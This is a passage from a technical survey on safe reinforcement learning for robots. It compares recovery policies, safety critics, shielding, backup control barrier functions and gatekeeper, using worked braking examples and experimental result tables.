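The result requires an exact critic and the best possible recovery policy, and both are difficult to learn from recorded data. A critic can badly underestimate the risk of an action missing from the data, and the Bellman equation passes that error back to earlier states. Zhang and colleagues avoid this with expectile regression, which estimates how well the best recorded actions turn out without evaluating any others. They still let the recovery policy choose unrecorded actions, because one of these may be better when every recorded action is dangerous.

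The critic and the recovery policy stay fixed after this training. The task policy therefore learns with the same rule for overriding its actions throughout, and a designer can reuse both with other task policies. The disadvantage is that the critic and the recovery policy can't learn about situations missing from the recorded data, even if the task policy later encounters them.

### Two policies that work against each other

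Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023), in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a three-stage method called TU-Recovery (TU stands for task-unaware). First, a random policy explores, and a critic learns how likely random actions are to end in danger. Next, a recovery policy learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with $-Q_{\text{risk}}$ as its reward at each step. The task policy starts learning only in the third stage, under the same kind of switch as in Recovery RL.

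The second stage trains the recovery policy to minimise the total risk over many steps instead of the risk of one action. The policy can learn to accept a step that raises the risk if later steps lower it, as when the car brakes and still gets closer to the wall. The first stage is harder to justify on a real machine. Random exploration causes uncontrolled failures, and the risk under random actions may differ greatly from the risk under a policy that heads straight for a goal.

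In their navigation experiments, Wang and colleagues found a conflict between the two trained policies. When an obstacle stands directly between a robot and its target, the task policy drives the robot towards the target until it enters the zone where the recovery policy takes over. The recovery policy drives it back out, the task policy drives it in again, and the robot stays at the border. This sometimes continued even after both policies had finished learning. If the obstacle is behind the robot, both policies move it in the same direction and do not conflict.

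Their remedy is an extra reward in risky states for proposing what the recovery policy would do:

$$\hat r = r+\alpha\, f(D(s))\,k(a,a_{\text{rec}}).$$

Here $D(s)$ is the estimated risk of the state. In the simplest case, $f$ is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. The function $k$ is largest when the two actions are equal, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the reward. Wang and colleagues report that this reward significantly reduced violations.

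They prove that with a very large $\alpha$, the recovery action has the highest immediate reward in a risky state. The proof covers only one step, and over a whole episode, a positive bonus given only in risky states could reward the agent for entering them repeatedly. Penalising disagreement with the recovery policy instead would avoid this, since an agent that follows the policy in risky states would gain nothing over one that stays out of them.

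### Switching when the critic is unsure

All of these switches fail if the critic gives a dangerous action a low risk because it has never encountered anything similar. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, add a second trigger for this case. Their critic has four outputs, $m$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which describe a distribution over possible risk values. The risk estimate comes from $m$, and the critic's uncertainty about it is

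$$\sigma^2_{\text{epi}}=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)} .$$

$\nu$ reflects how much evidence supports the estimate, so little evidence means high uncertainty. The recovery policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty reaches its threshold. A common alternative is to train several critics and measure how much they disagree, but this takes longer to compute. On the physical robot, SEVI's critic took 2.6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 8.2 milliseconds for a group of critics.

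Shithil and Liu also train the recovery policy differently, from human demonstrations. Exploring near failures can damage a real robot, so they had a person steer the robot by remote control from near-failure states back to safety. They collected 150 such recoveries for each simulated task and 200 for the physical one. They train the policy to lower the critic's risk estimate while staying close to the demonstrated actions.

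In the physical task, a robot arm learned to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or touching the rest of the circuit board. Each method had three training sessions of three hours. The table gives the average number of unsafe events per training run for this task and two simulated ones, with the final success rate in brackets.

| Method | Pull out a block | Fit a nut on a peg | Plug in a USB connector |
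|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery policy | 270 (67%) | 450 (52%) | 56 (71%) |
| Ordinary critic and recovery policy | 220 (75%) | 358 (61%) | 35 (68%) |
| SEVI, risk trigger only | 234 (77%) | 360 (63%) | 32 (66%) |
| SEVI, both triggers | 154 (81%) | 310 (67%) | 15 (83%) |

The last three methods used the same recovery policy. With only the risk trigger, SEVI had about as many unsafe events as the ordinary critic, so the improvement came from the uncertainty trigger. But the critic still detected only 57% of unsafe USB attempts when Shithil and Liu changed the cable layout or added distracting objects.

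### What the task policy learns from being overridden

If the task policy proposes accelerating towards the wall and the recovery policy brakes, training can record either action.

Recording the executed action describes the physics correctly, but it leaves the task policy with no data on accelerating near the wall. If the policy has a high value estimate for that action, it keeps proposing it. Recovery RL therefore relabels the step with the proposed action before training the task policy, while the safety critic still learns from the executed action. In the block task, the agent hardly ever succeeded without relabelling.

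Relabelling teaches the task policy that accelerating towards a wall leads to braking. This is true only when the recovery policy is attached to the car, as it is during training. The task policy learns to avoid proposing the unsafe action because the override delays the task. If the override causes no delay, however, training does not discourage the proposal, and the car may crash if someone later removes the recovery policy.

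SEVI stores the executed actions instead, and overrides still became less frequent in the training run that Shithil and Liu plotted. Their task policy also learned from 50 successful demonstrations, which may have kept its proposed actions reasonable.

Longer recoveries make the problem worse. During a seven-step recovery, the task policy proposes seven actions, perhaps none of which affects what the car does. The decision that caused the trouble came before the recovery began, so its consequences are hard to trace. The recovery policy may also generate a large share of the training data. In one of the SafeExplorer experiments described below, it chose 28% of all actions during training.

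Penalising the task policy for each override directly trains it to avoid danger, and Krasowski and colleagues found that the penalty helped. DMPS, a shield that plans ahead, also penalises the task policy for triggering it. If the penalty applies at every step, a seven-step recovery incurs seven times the penalty of a single correction. This discourages the agent from going far into danger, but too large a penalty can keep it away from narrow passages it needs to use.

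### A gradient for episodes with two policies

PPO makes a policy's successful actions more likely, assuming that the policy chose them. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) derive a version of PPO for episodes in which a fixed recovery policy takes over when the state is outside a region $\mathcal{R}$ chosen by the designer.

The probability of an episode is a product of four kinds of factor: the starting state, the dynamics, the task policy's choices inside $\mathcal{R}$ and the recovery policy's choices outside it. Only the task policy's choices depend on its parameters $\theta$. The other factors disappear when one differentiates the logarithm of the product, which leaves

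$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[G\sum_{t} w_t\,\nabla_\theta \ell_t\Big].$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the log-probability that the task policy assigns to the action at step $t$, and $w_t$ is 1 inside $\mathcal{R}$ and 0 outside it. $G$ is the total discounted reward of the episode, and $J$ is its average when both policies act. This method, called masking, leaves the recovery steps out of the policy update but still counts their effect on $G$. It doesn't need the probabilities of the recovery actions, so it works with a deterministic recovery controller. Importance sampling, the usual correction for data from another policy, divides by those probabilities and is undefined for such a controller.

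Masking is valid only if the decision to switch depends on the state alone. In Recovery RL it also depends on the proposed action, so changing $\theta$ changes how often the recovery policy acts, and the formula leaves out that effect. Relabelling works for this kind of switch in an on-policy algorithm too, as long as the critic and the recovery policy stay fixed while the agent collects a batch of data. The override is then part of how the environment responds to a proposed action.

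Daneshmand and colleagues describe relabelling as a source of bias in on-policy training. But if the switch depends only on the state, an action proposed during recovery doesn't affect what follows, so its contribution to the gradient averages to zero. Relabelling then adds noise rather than bias, although PPO trains on each batch several times and may fit some of that noise.

Treating the recovery actions as the task policy's own causes bias, which severely hurt performance in the tests. On a simulated four-legged Go1 robot, removing the masking cut the reward of one version of the method from 4,641 to 193 and raised the number of falls from about 1,400 to 117,000.

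| Treatment of a recovery step | What the task policy learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Record the executed action | what the recovery action leads to | no result for its own proposal; biased in PPO |
| Record the proposed action | what happens when it makes that proposal | may come to depend on the recovery policy |
| Subtract a penalty | to avoid being overridden | the right size varies between tasks |
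| Leave the step out of the policy update | which earlier actions led to recovery | nothing about how to act in danger |

### Assigning value across a whole recovery

PPO also uses a second network to estimate the future reward from each state. During a recovery, that network would learn each value from its own estimate for the next state, and errors could build up over the segment. SafeExplorer replaces these estimates with a direct calculation. Suppose a recovery starts at step $t$, lasts $k$ steps and earns no task reward. If the dynamics and the recovery policy are deterministic, then

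$$V(s_t)=\begin{cases}\gamma^{k}\,V(s_{t+k}) & \text{if the agent returns to } \mathcal{R},\\ \gamma^{k-1}\,r_{\text{end}} & \text{if it fails,}\end{cases}$$

where $r_{\text{end}}$ is the reward on the final step. The method fills in the corresponding value at every step of the recovery, so the whole segment acts like one long transition.

If the car's seven-step recovery returns it to a state worth 100 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the value at the start of the recovery is $0.99^7 \times 100$, or about 93. The last action before the recovery led to a state worth about 7 less than the one the car eventually reached. A recovery of 159 steps, the average for one robot in the experiments, reduces the value from 100 to about 20. Discounting therefore discourages long recoveries without a separate penalty.

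When the dynamics are random, the calculation is noisier because it uses one sample of the possible outcomes. It also depends on the learned estimate $V(s_{t+k})$ for the state after the recovery.

Masking does not teach the task policy how to act outside $\mathcal{R}$. SafeExplorer adds an imitation term that makes recovery actions more likely there, using only successful recoveries. Like a buffer of whole recoveries, this term uses every step of a successful sequence, but it trains the task policy on the actions instead of storing them for replay.

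### What SafeExplorer's experiments found

Daneshmand and colleagues trained three simulated walking robots, with ten runs for each method. HalfCheetah moves in a plane, Ant has four legs and moves in three dimensions, and Go1 is a model of a commercial four-legged robot. The table gives the average number of falls over all of training.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without recovery | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
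| Recovery with relabelling | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
| Recovery with relabelling and a penalty | 1,135 | 55,202 | 5,410 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |

SafeExplorer fell 21 to 255 times less often than PPO. CPO had similarly few falls on HalfCheetah and Ant, as did the Lagrangian method on HalfCheetah, but SafeExplorer earned more reward than they did on those tasks. On Ant, SafeExplorer's reward was 2,698, compared with 1,153 for CPO and 76 for recovery with relabelling.

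For the relabelling row, Daneshmand and colleagues put Recovery RL's relabelling rule into PPO and added SafeExplorer's switch and recovery policy, but no learned safety critic, so the row does not test the original Recovery RL. Tuning helped such versions somewhat. With a larger penalty, the version with relabelling and a penalty fell 738 times on HalfCheetah and earned slightly more reward than SafeExplorer, though the difference in reward was within the variation between runs. No setting they tried worked on Ant.

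The counts also leave out the falls that occurred while the recovery policies were learning: 168 for HalfCheetah, 17,723 for Ant and 5,469 for Go1. Adding them to SafeExplorer's total cuts its advantage over PPO to factors of 21, 2.0 and 2.8. These falls still happen even if a designer moves them into a simulator or a padded test rig, or spreads them over several training runs.

The results depend on imitation as well as masking. On Ant, the version with masking and the value calculation but no imitation fell about 35,000 times and earned a reward of only 174. Ant's recovery policy was unreliable, so an agent that depended on it kept getting into danger and falling. Imitating only the successful recoveries stopped this pattern, and did much better than weighting each recovery by its estimated change in value.

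The region $\mathcal{R}$ mattered just as much on HalfCheetah. SafeExplorer starts with a small region and enlarges it during training, so the recovery policy intervenes early while the task policy still performs poorly. With a region of constant size, HalfCheetah fell at least 1,400 times on average instead of 15. But on Go1, a constant region of half the maximum size led to fewer than half as many falls as the growing region, with about the same reward.

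Some of the robots learned to do without the recovery policy. With it switched off, SafeExplorer's Ant still earned a reward of about 3,100. Go1 earned less without its recovery policy than with it, and at the end of training the recovery policy still chose about 5% of the actions. Whether the task policy can work alone matters because the gradient improves the performance of the two policies together. Daneshmand and colleagues bound the difference between this joint performance and that of the task policy alone, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound is informative only if the task policy by itself would spend less than 1% of its (discounted) time outside $\mathcal{R}$.

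### Signs of trouble

Rapid switching is easy to find in a log of which policy acted at each step. Shithil and Liu saw it early in training, near the boundaries of failure. If the estimated risk hovers around a single threshold, using two can help, as in the latched systems described earlier. For example, the recovery policy could take over at a risk of 0.3 and keep control until the task policy proposes an action with a risk below 0.1.

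When a robot's target lies behind an obstacle, two thresholds only make the robot go back and forth over a longer distance. The task policy must learn a way around the obstacle, so its training has to change. This can be done by relabelling the data, if the overrides are missing from it, or by penalizing the task policy for differing from the recovery policy in dangerous states.

A task policy may also keep proposing unsafe actions long after it has learned the task. The share of overridden steps should fall during training. If it stays high, the designer should first check how training records those steps. A policy trained with masking receives no correction in dangerous states, so it needs imitation or another training signal there. A policy trained with relabelling may not change because overrides carry no penalty, in which case adding a small one is worth trying.

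The recovery policy itself may be the cause, as on Ant. A bad enough recovery policy is worse than none, and on Walker2D, another simulated robot, weak ones led to about three times as many falls as plain PPO. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring, before any task training, how often a recovery policy rescues the robot from states that would otherwise end in a fall. The reward a recovery policy earned in its own training did not predict how well it would do.

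A critic trained on too few failures is harder to notice because its estimates look the same as good ones. The best evidence is which policy was in control when a failure happened. On the da Vinci robot, the recovery policy was inactive at every recorded failure, so the critic had underestimated the risk. In the first block task, the recovery policy was already active in 95% of failures, so the critic had flagged the risk, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy responded badly.

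When the critic misses dangers, the first remedy is to collect more failures of different kinds, in a simulator or at low speed, and the second is to add an uncertainty trigger like SEVI's. Lowering the threshold helps only if the critic assigns some risk to the missed states. The early failures should also stay in the training data, because new ones become rare as the recovery policy improves, and a critic trained only on recent experience would have fewer and fewer failures to learn from.

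## Checking that a backup policy can always bring the agent back

A designer may find out that a learned recovery policy is too weak only when the agent already depends on it. Shielding checks that the agent can return to safety before it takes a risk. Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields to reinforcement learning in 2018, for systems with a finite number of states. They computed each shield in advance from a specification in formal logic, such as a rule that a tank must never run empty. According to *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025), a shield had to enforce the specification correctly and interfere with the agent as little as possible. The computation needed to check every state in advance can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and a robot that moves through new surroundings needs those surroundings in its state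 as well. Later methods therefore check only the agent's current situation, by simulating it while the agent runs.

### Model predictive shielding

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, starts from a backup policy and an invariant set in which that policy can keep the agent for ever without a failure. For the car in the earlier sections, the backup policy is full braking, and the invariant set contains every position short of the wall at speed zero. At each step the shield does the following:

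1. Simulate the task policy's proposed action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, simulate the backup policy for up to $N$ steps.
3. If the simulated path reaches the invariant set without a failure, execute the proposed action.
4. If the path fails first, or the $N$ steps run out, execute the backup policy's action instead.

Suppose the car is 8 m from the wall, moving towards it at 4 m/s, and acts every half second. The table shows the simulation for two proposals.

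| Simulated moment | Proposal: accelerate at 2 m/s² | Proposal: coast |
|---|---|---|
| After the proposed action | 5.75 m, 5 m/s | 6.00 m, 4 m/s |
| After 1 step of braking | 3.50 m, 4 m/s | 4.25 m, 3 m/s |
| After 2 steps | 1.75 m, 3 m/s | 3.00 m, 2 m/s |
| After 3 steps | 0.50 m, 2 m/s | 2.25 m, 1 m/s |
| After 4 steps | hits the wall | 2.00 m, stopped |

The shield allows coasting and replaces acceleration with full braking. It does not try intermediate values, such as the 1.63 m/s² that the stopping-margin check allowed in the same state.

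If $N$ is too small for the car to come to a stop in the simulation, the shield rejects coasting too. A short horizon therefore reduces the car's progress but not its safety. A time limit on the calculation has the same effect, as long as the shield rejects the action when time runs out.

The simulated braking is a complete recovery sequence, but the car may never carry it out in full. After one step of braking, the task policy proposes a new action, and if that action passes the check, the task policy regains control. Bastani gives the example of a running robot whose backup policy brings it to a standstill. The shield may slow the robot for a few steps and then let it keep running. In the terms used earlier, this is an unlatched system, so it can switch rapidly between the task policy and the backup policy.

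### The proof and its assumptions

Let $R$ be the set of states that are recoverable under the backup policy, meaning those from which the policy reaches the invariant set within the horizon without a failure. If the agent starts in $R$ and the shield always has an action that keeps it there, the agent never leaves $R$, by the induction given for one-step corrections.

The backup policy supplies that action. From any state in $R$, it leads the agent along a path to the invariant set. After the first step, the rest of the path still leads there, so the next state is also in $R$. The shield executes a different action only if the check shows that it also leads to a state in $R$. The invariant set is part of $R$, and no state in $R$ is a failure, so an agent that starts in the invariant set never fails.

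The designer never has to write $R$ down, because the simulation tests membership one state at a time. The argument rests on these assumptions:

- The dynamics are known and contain no randomness, so the real backup manoeuvre goes exactly as it did in the simulation. This includes the limits and delays of the motors and brakes.
- The agent knows its own state and where the obstacles are. If obstacles move, the simulation has to predict their movement.
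- The backup policy really can keep the agent in the invariant set for ever, and that set contains no failures.
- The agent starts in the invariant set. A start anywhere in $R$ would also do.
- The backup action is ready in time, even when the check is not.
- Nothing goes wrong between two steps, since the proof covers only the states at which the agent acts.

The proof holds for any neural network as the task policy, however badly trained, and it holds even if the backup policy is poor at recovering. If the backup policy brakes too gently, $R$ is smaller and the shield intervenes more often.

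### Where the backup policy comes from

Bastani builds the backup policy from two parts. An equilibrium policy holds the robot at a point where it can rest safely, such as standing upright or hovering. A recovery policy is meant to bring the robot to such a point, and can be trained with reinforcement learning. Training starts from states the task policy reaches after a random number of steps, because those are the states the recovery policy will have to recover from.

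A learned recovery policy is much less of a risk here than in the methods of the previous section, where a weak one could lead to more falls than having none. The shield simulates the recovery policy from the state in question and relies on it only if it succeeds in simulation.

At an unstable equilibrium, such as a pole balanced on a cart, the robot needs constant small corrections. Bastani uses a linear controller for this and computes a region around the equilibrium in which the controller provably works. The computation requires polynomial dynamics. For other systems, including the cart-pole in his tests, he approximates the dynamics with a polynomial, so the proof does not strictly apply to them.

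In those tests, the cart had to move to the right without letting the pole tilt by more than 0.15 radians. The task policy had learned on 200-step episodes and was safe at that length even without a shield. On 1,000-step episodes, its safety fell to almost zero, but the shielded version stayed safe throughout. A shield with only the equilibrium policy was just as safe, but the cart hardly moved because it could never leave the small region around the equilibrium.

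### Backup control barrier functions

Model predictive shielding can only accept or replace an action, whereas backup control barrier functions use the same simulated manoeuvre to adjust it. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) explains the method step by step.

Let $\varphi_\tau(x)$ be the state that the backup policy would reach from $x$ after a time $\tau$. Let $h_C$ be a margin that is negative only in failure states, and let $h_S$ be a function that is non-negative exactly in the small invariant set where the manoeuvre should end. With a horizon $T$, the barrier function is

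$$h(x)=\min\Big\{\min_{0\le\tau\le T} h_C\big(\varphi_\tau(x)\big),\ h_S\big(\varphi_T(x)\big)\Big\}.$$

$h(x)$ is the worst margin along the whole simulated manoeuvre, including its end point. If $h(x)\ge 0$, the state is recoverable under the backup policy. For a car that brakes with deceleration $a$, the first part is the stopping margin, $d - v^2/2a$.

At every moment the filter chooses the action $u$ closest to the task policy's proposal $u_0$ that satisfies the barrier condition:

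$$\min_u\ \|u-u_0\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h + \alpha(h)\ \ge\ 0 .$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Under this condition, the margin can shrink quickly when it is large but cannot shrink when it is zero. Chen and colleagues impose the condition separately at many points along the simulated manoeuvre, which is slightly stricter but easier to compute.

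If $h\ge 0$ and $\alpha$ is suitable inside the small invariant set, the backup policy's action always satisfies these constraints, so the filter always has at least one action to choose from. This is because an agent that follows the backup policy stays on the path it has just simulated, so the margins along that path do not change.

For the car 8 m from the wall at 4 m/s, the margin $h$ is 4 m. If the car accelerates towards the wall at $u$, the margin changes at a rate of $-v(1+u/a)$. With $\alpha(h)=h$, measured per second, the condition becomes $4(1+u/2)\le 4$, so $u$ can be at most zero. When the task policy proposes full acceleration, this filter makes the car coast, whereas model predictive shielding makes it brake.

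With $\alpha(h)=2h$, the filter would allow full acceleration at that moment. This is safe only if the filter rechecks the condition almost continuously, because after half a second of full acceleration the car could no longer stop in time.

### gatekeeper and the time of the switch

A third method, gatekeeper, lets the agent postpone the switch to the backup policy. Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, set out its theory. It simulates the task policy for a time $T_S$ and the backup policy after that, and it looks for the largest $T_S$ that works:

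$$T_S^{*}(x)=\max\{\,T_S\in[0,T_H] : \text{the simulated path is valid}\,\}.$$

A path is valid if it contains no failure and ends in the invariant set. The search considers delays up to $T_H$. When it finds a valid path, the agent commits to that path. If a later search finds none, the agent keeps following its earlier path, which is still safe.

Agrawal and Panagou also bound how much this costs the task. If $L(t)$ measures how far the agent departs from its intended path at time $t$, there is no departure before the switch. The committed path is therefore worse than the best safe path by at most

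$$\int_{T_S}^{T_H} L(t)\,dt .$$

If the intended path is safe throughout and ends in the invariant set, the agent can switch at $T_H$ and the bound is zero. The agent can compute the bound while it runs, so its operators can treat a large value as a warning that the filter is delaying the mission.

In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) write all three methods in the same notation and compare the states in which each method leaves the task policy's action unchanged.

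| Method | What it chooses | When it leaves the task policy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model predictive shielding | yes or no to the proposed action | the path is valid for $T_S=\Delta t$, one control step |
| Backup barrier function | the closest action that meets the constraints | the proposed action already meets them |
| gatekeeper | the time of the switch | the path is valid for some $T_S>0$ |

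The table implies that gatekeeper leaves the task policy in control in every state where model predictive shielding does, as long as $\Delta t$ is no larger than $T_H$. Under that condition, gatekeeper's search includes $\Delta t$, so if the path is valid for a switch after $\Delta t$, $T_S^{*}$ is at least $\Delta t$ and the task policy keeps control.

The relation to backup barrier functions is a little weaker. Suppose the barrier filter is inactive in a state and in all recoverable states close to it. The task policy can then run for a short time without leaving the recoverable states, and gatekeeper can switch at the end of that time. Kim and colleagues exclude states on the edge of the filter's inactive region, because the filter might act there as soon as the task policy starts. The time before the switch can also be shorter than $\Delta t$, so an implementation that tries only multiples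 of $\Delta t$ may miss it.

### Judging a path by its exit

Kim and colleagues mainly criticise all these filters for judging safety by whether the backup manoeuvre works. A filter can therefore stop a task policy that would not have failed, merely because the backup manoeuvre is temporarily blocked.

Suppose the warehouse robot has to cross an aisle. Crossing takes four seconds, a forklift will arrive in eight, and the backup policy is to stop on the spot. Driving straight across is safe, but if the robot stops in the aisle, the forklift hits it. Model predictive shielding therefore rejects the first step into the aisle, and the robot waits at the edge. The gatekeeper search also checks stopping after five seconds, when the robot is on the other side. That path is valid, so the robot crosses.

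Kim and colleagues tested a similar situation in simulation. A robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s had to get through a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly came through at 3 m/s. The backup policy was to drive into a pocket in the side wall and stay there. In a second test, a car followed a clear lane on a five-lane highway, with another vehicle in the next lane. Its backup policy was to change to an empty lane beyond that vehicle. The table gives averages over five trials of each test.

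| Test | Method | Steps under the task policy | Goal reached | Computing time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 1.3 ms |
| Hallway | Backup barrier function | 28.8% | no | 10.3 ms |
| Hallway | gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 10.9 ms |
| Highway | Model predictive shielding | 67.5% | yes | 2.6 ms |
| Highway | Backup barrier function | 60.8% | yes | 27.9 ms |
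| Highway | gatekeeper | 100% | yes | 3.6 ms |

In the hallway, the first two methods sent the robot back into the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, so it never got through. With gatekeeper, the robot hid once, let the obstacle pass and then drove to the goal. On the highway, the first two methods made the car change lanes even though its own lane was clear. Checking all the switching times in parallel cut gatekeeper's computing time in the hallway to 1.3 milliseconds.

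Five trials is a small sample, and Panagou is an author of both the comparison and gatekeeper. The tests also favor gatekeeper because in each one the way out is blocked at first and opens later. When a car drives straight at a wall, waiting never makes braking easier, so gatekeeper's search would have no advantage over a single check.

Searching over the switching time only partly answers the criticism. Within $T_H$, the path must still reach a point from which the backup policy works. A drone whose backup is to land would be stopped from making a safe flight over a lake if it took longer than $T_H$ to come within reach of the shore. A longer $T_H$ helps, but it requires more computation and predicting further into the future.

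Postponing the switch also reduces protection. The backup policy works from every state the agent visits under model predictive shielding, but under gatekeeper it may work only from the planned switching point. If the forklift speeds up while the robot is halfway across the aisle, the robot may be unable either to stop or to finish crossing. The proof rules this out only by assuming that the prediction was right.

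### When the outcome is partly random

The simplest shield simulates one future, which is not enough if wind, friction or sensor noise can change the outcome. In *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, Li and Bastani (2019) simulate many possible futures. Their backup controller plans a path to a resting point and steers back towards it whenever a disturbance pushes the robot off. The shield draws random disturbances, records where the robot ends up at each step, and fits a box around the results. These boxes form a tube around the planned path, and the check passes if the whole tube avoids failure and its end lies inside the invariant set.

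To be confident that a box contains all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the possible outcomes, they require a number of samples $M$ with

$$M\ \ge\ \frac{n\log(2eM/n)+\log(4/\delta)}{\varepsilon^{2}} ,$$

where $n$ is the number of state variables, $\delta$ is the chance that the sampling misleads the shield, and $e$ is about 2.718. With four variables and both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at 1%, this gives about 600,000 samples. Even that is too few, because the proof counts one degree of freedom per dimension of the box, although each dimension has two bounds. The correct number is nearly twice as large.

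Li and Bastani used 1,500 samples, computed the tube once from a single starting state and reused it everywhere, and estimated the invariant set by sampling. They acknowledge that these shortcuts break the guarantee. Even without them, the guarantee would cover only the next step: if the current state is recoverable with high probability, the next one probably is too. Permanent safety cannot be guaranteed under their assumptions because every step brings a new chance of a large disturbance.

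The method still did well on a cart-pole and two tasks in which a particle moves among obstacles, using 50 scenarios and three random seeds for each. The robust shield was safe in every case. The original shield, which ignores disturbances, was only slightly safer than the task policy alone, so the assumption that nothing is random matters a great deal in practice. On the hardest task, the robust shield lowered the chance of reaching the goal by about 20%.

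Statistical model predictive shielding, by Bastani and colleagues, avoids boxes and simply counts simulated recoveries. If the true risk of a failed recovery were $\varepsilon$ or more, then $K$ simulations would all succeed with a probability of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^K$. To make that probability smaller than $\delta$, the shield needs roughly

$$K \ge \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log\big(1/(1-\varepsilon)\big)}$$

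successes in a row. For a risk of one in 10,000 and $\delta = 0.01$, that is about 46,000 simulations for every decision.

Backup barrier functions have similar extensions. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) puts estimated model parameters into the constraints, and *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) deals with errors in the estimated state.

### A shield that learns the dynamics

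The methods above need a model of the dynamics from the start. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli let the agent learn one. The learned model is a Gaussian process, which gives a best guess for each prediction and a range that is wide where data are scarce. The shield uses this model to simulate the proposed action followed by the backup policy, and at each step it computes an ellipsoid that should contain the true state. The shield allows the action if no ellipsoid contains a failure state and the last one lies inside the invariant set.

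Because the backup policy is linear, the shield can calculate the ellipsoids directly instead of sampling. A stricter tolerance makes the ellipsoids larger but doesn't make the calculation slower. On the cart-pole, with a horizon of 20 steps and 1,000 data points, the calculation took 1.7 seconds, compared with 36 seconds for 5,000 sampled paths, but that is still far too slow for a robot that acts ten times a second.

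With a tolerance of one in 10,000 per step, which matches most of the bounds in the results, an episode of 200 steps is safe with a probability of at least 98%, and one of 1,000 steps with at least 90%. This holds under several conditions:

- The agent starts in the invariant set.
- The designer supplies the linear backup policy and its invariant set.
- The dynamics have no sudden jumps.
- The Gaussian process does not understate its own uncertainty.
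- The distribution of predicted states stays close to a Gaussian one.

The second condition weakens the claim that the dynamics can be unknown. In the experiments, Goodall and Belardinelli computed the backup policies from each system's equations or simulator, so the designer knew the dynamics even though the agent did not. The last condition was not always met. In one obstacle task, the predictions failed a test for a Gaussian distribution at 13 of 21 steps, although most of the deviations were small.

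At the end of training, the shielded agent was safe in all ten tasks, over five training runs each. Here are four of them, with the average return and, in brackets, the probability of staying safe:

| Task | Gaussian process shield | Model predictive shielding | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, moving to a target | 30.7 (100%) | 43.2 (100%) | 152.0 (98%) |
| Mountain car | 91.3 (100%) | 85.1 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) |
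| Second obstacle task | 22.9 (100%) | −1.8 (100%) | 15.3 (94%) |
| Hopper | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (98%) |

The new shield matched or beat model predictive shielding on three of the four tests, which is a good result because model predictive shielding had the exact dynamics and no noise. Dynamic model predictive shielding, a version that plans the recovery, had the same advantages. CPO, the constrained learning method from the earlier sections, had neither a model nor a backup policy.

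The agent broke the constraints early in training, while the Gaussian process was still inaccurate, which limits the value of the guarantee. A designer who needs safety from the first step would have to collect the initial data some other way.

The other is the Hopper, a one-legged robot that should hop forwards. Its invariant set was so small that the shield overrode every action the task policy chose. The robot earned its 1,000 points by standing upright for 1,000 steps. Goodall and Belardinelli report this and conclude that complex robots need better backup policies with larger invariant sets. Until then, perfect safety in a results table may only mean that the agent did nothing, so safety results should always include the share of overridden steps.

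### Outside the recoverable states

All these guarantees assume that the agent starts in a recoverable state. A push, a worn brake or a person stepping into its path can leave it in an unrecoverable one. The methods still try to produce an action there, but the proofs no longer apply.

With model predictive shielding, the agent executes the backup action, as it does after any other rejection. The algorithm does not test whether the backup policy can still succeed from the current state. The car 3 m from the wall at 4 m/s brakes fully and hits the wall at 2 m/s, the lowest impact speed that braking allows. If the proposed action leads back into $R$, the shield accepts it, and the guarantee holds again from there.

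The robust version tries to find a new way back from the current state. With gatekeeper, the agent keeps its last committed path, but a push moves it off that path. Agrawal and Panagou guarantee safety only if the agent starts with a valid committed path.

Backup barrier functions can behave worse, because their constraint requires the margin $h$ to rise whenever it is negative. For the car 3 m from the wall, $h$ is −1 m and has to rise at 1 m/s or faster, but even full braking only keeps it constant. No action satisfies the constraint, so the optimisation has no solution and the designer has to specify what the agent does instead.

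Even when the filter's constraint has a solution, the action it chooses can be the wrong one. Suppose the backup policy brakes at 1 m/s², although the brakes can manage 2 m/s². The car is 5 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s. The backup policy would need 8 m to stop, so $h$ is −3 m, but full braking would stop the car 1 m before the wall. With $\alpha(h)=h$ and a task policy that tries to accelerate, the filter first brakes at about 1.8 m/s² and then more gently, because the constraint requires only gradual improvement. The car hits the wall at about 0.7 m/s. Outside the recoverable states, the smallest permitted correction is a poor rule, and a designer should switch to the strongest recovery available.

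To detect this situation, the shield can run one more simulation whenever it rejects a proposed action, following the backup policy from the current state without taking that action first. If the simulated path reaches the invariant set, the rejection was routine. If it does not, the system should record that the guarantee has lapsed and stop treating the backup policy as the only option. For example, a car that can no longer stop in time may still be able to steer around the obstacle, but if its backup policy only brakes, the system must search other sequences of actions to find that maneuver.

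## Planning a recovery sequence with a model

A planner can find ways out of danger that the designer did not build in. It uses a model of the dynamics to predict where many action sequences would lead, then chooses the best one it finds. Its choice depends on the objective it maximises and the states it is allowed to pass through.

### Dynamic model predictive shielding

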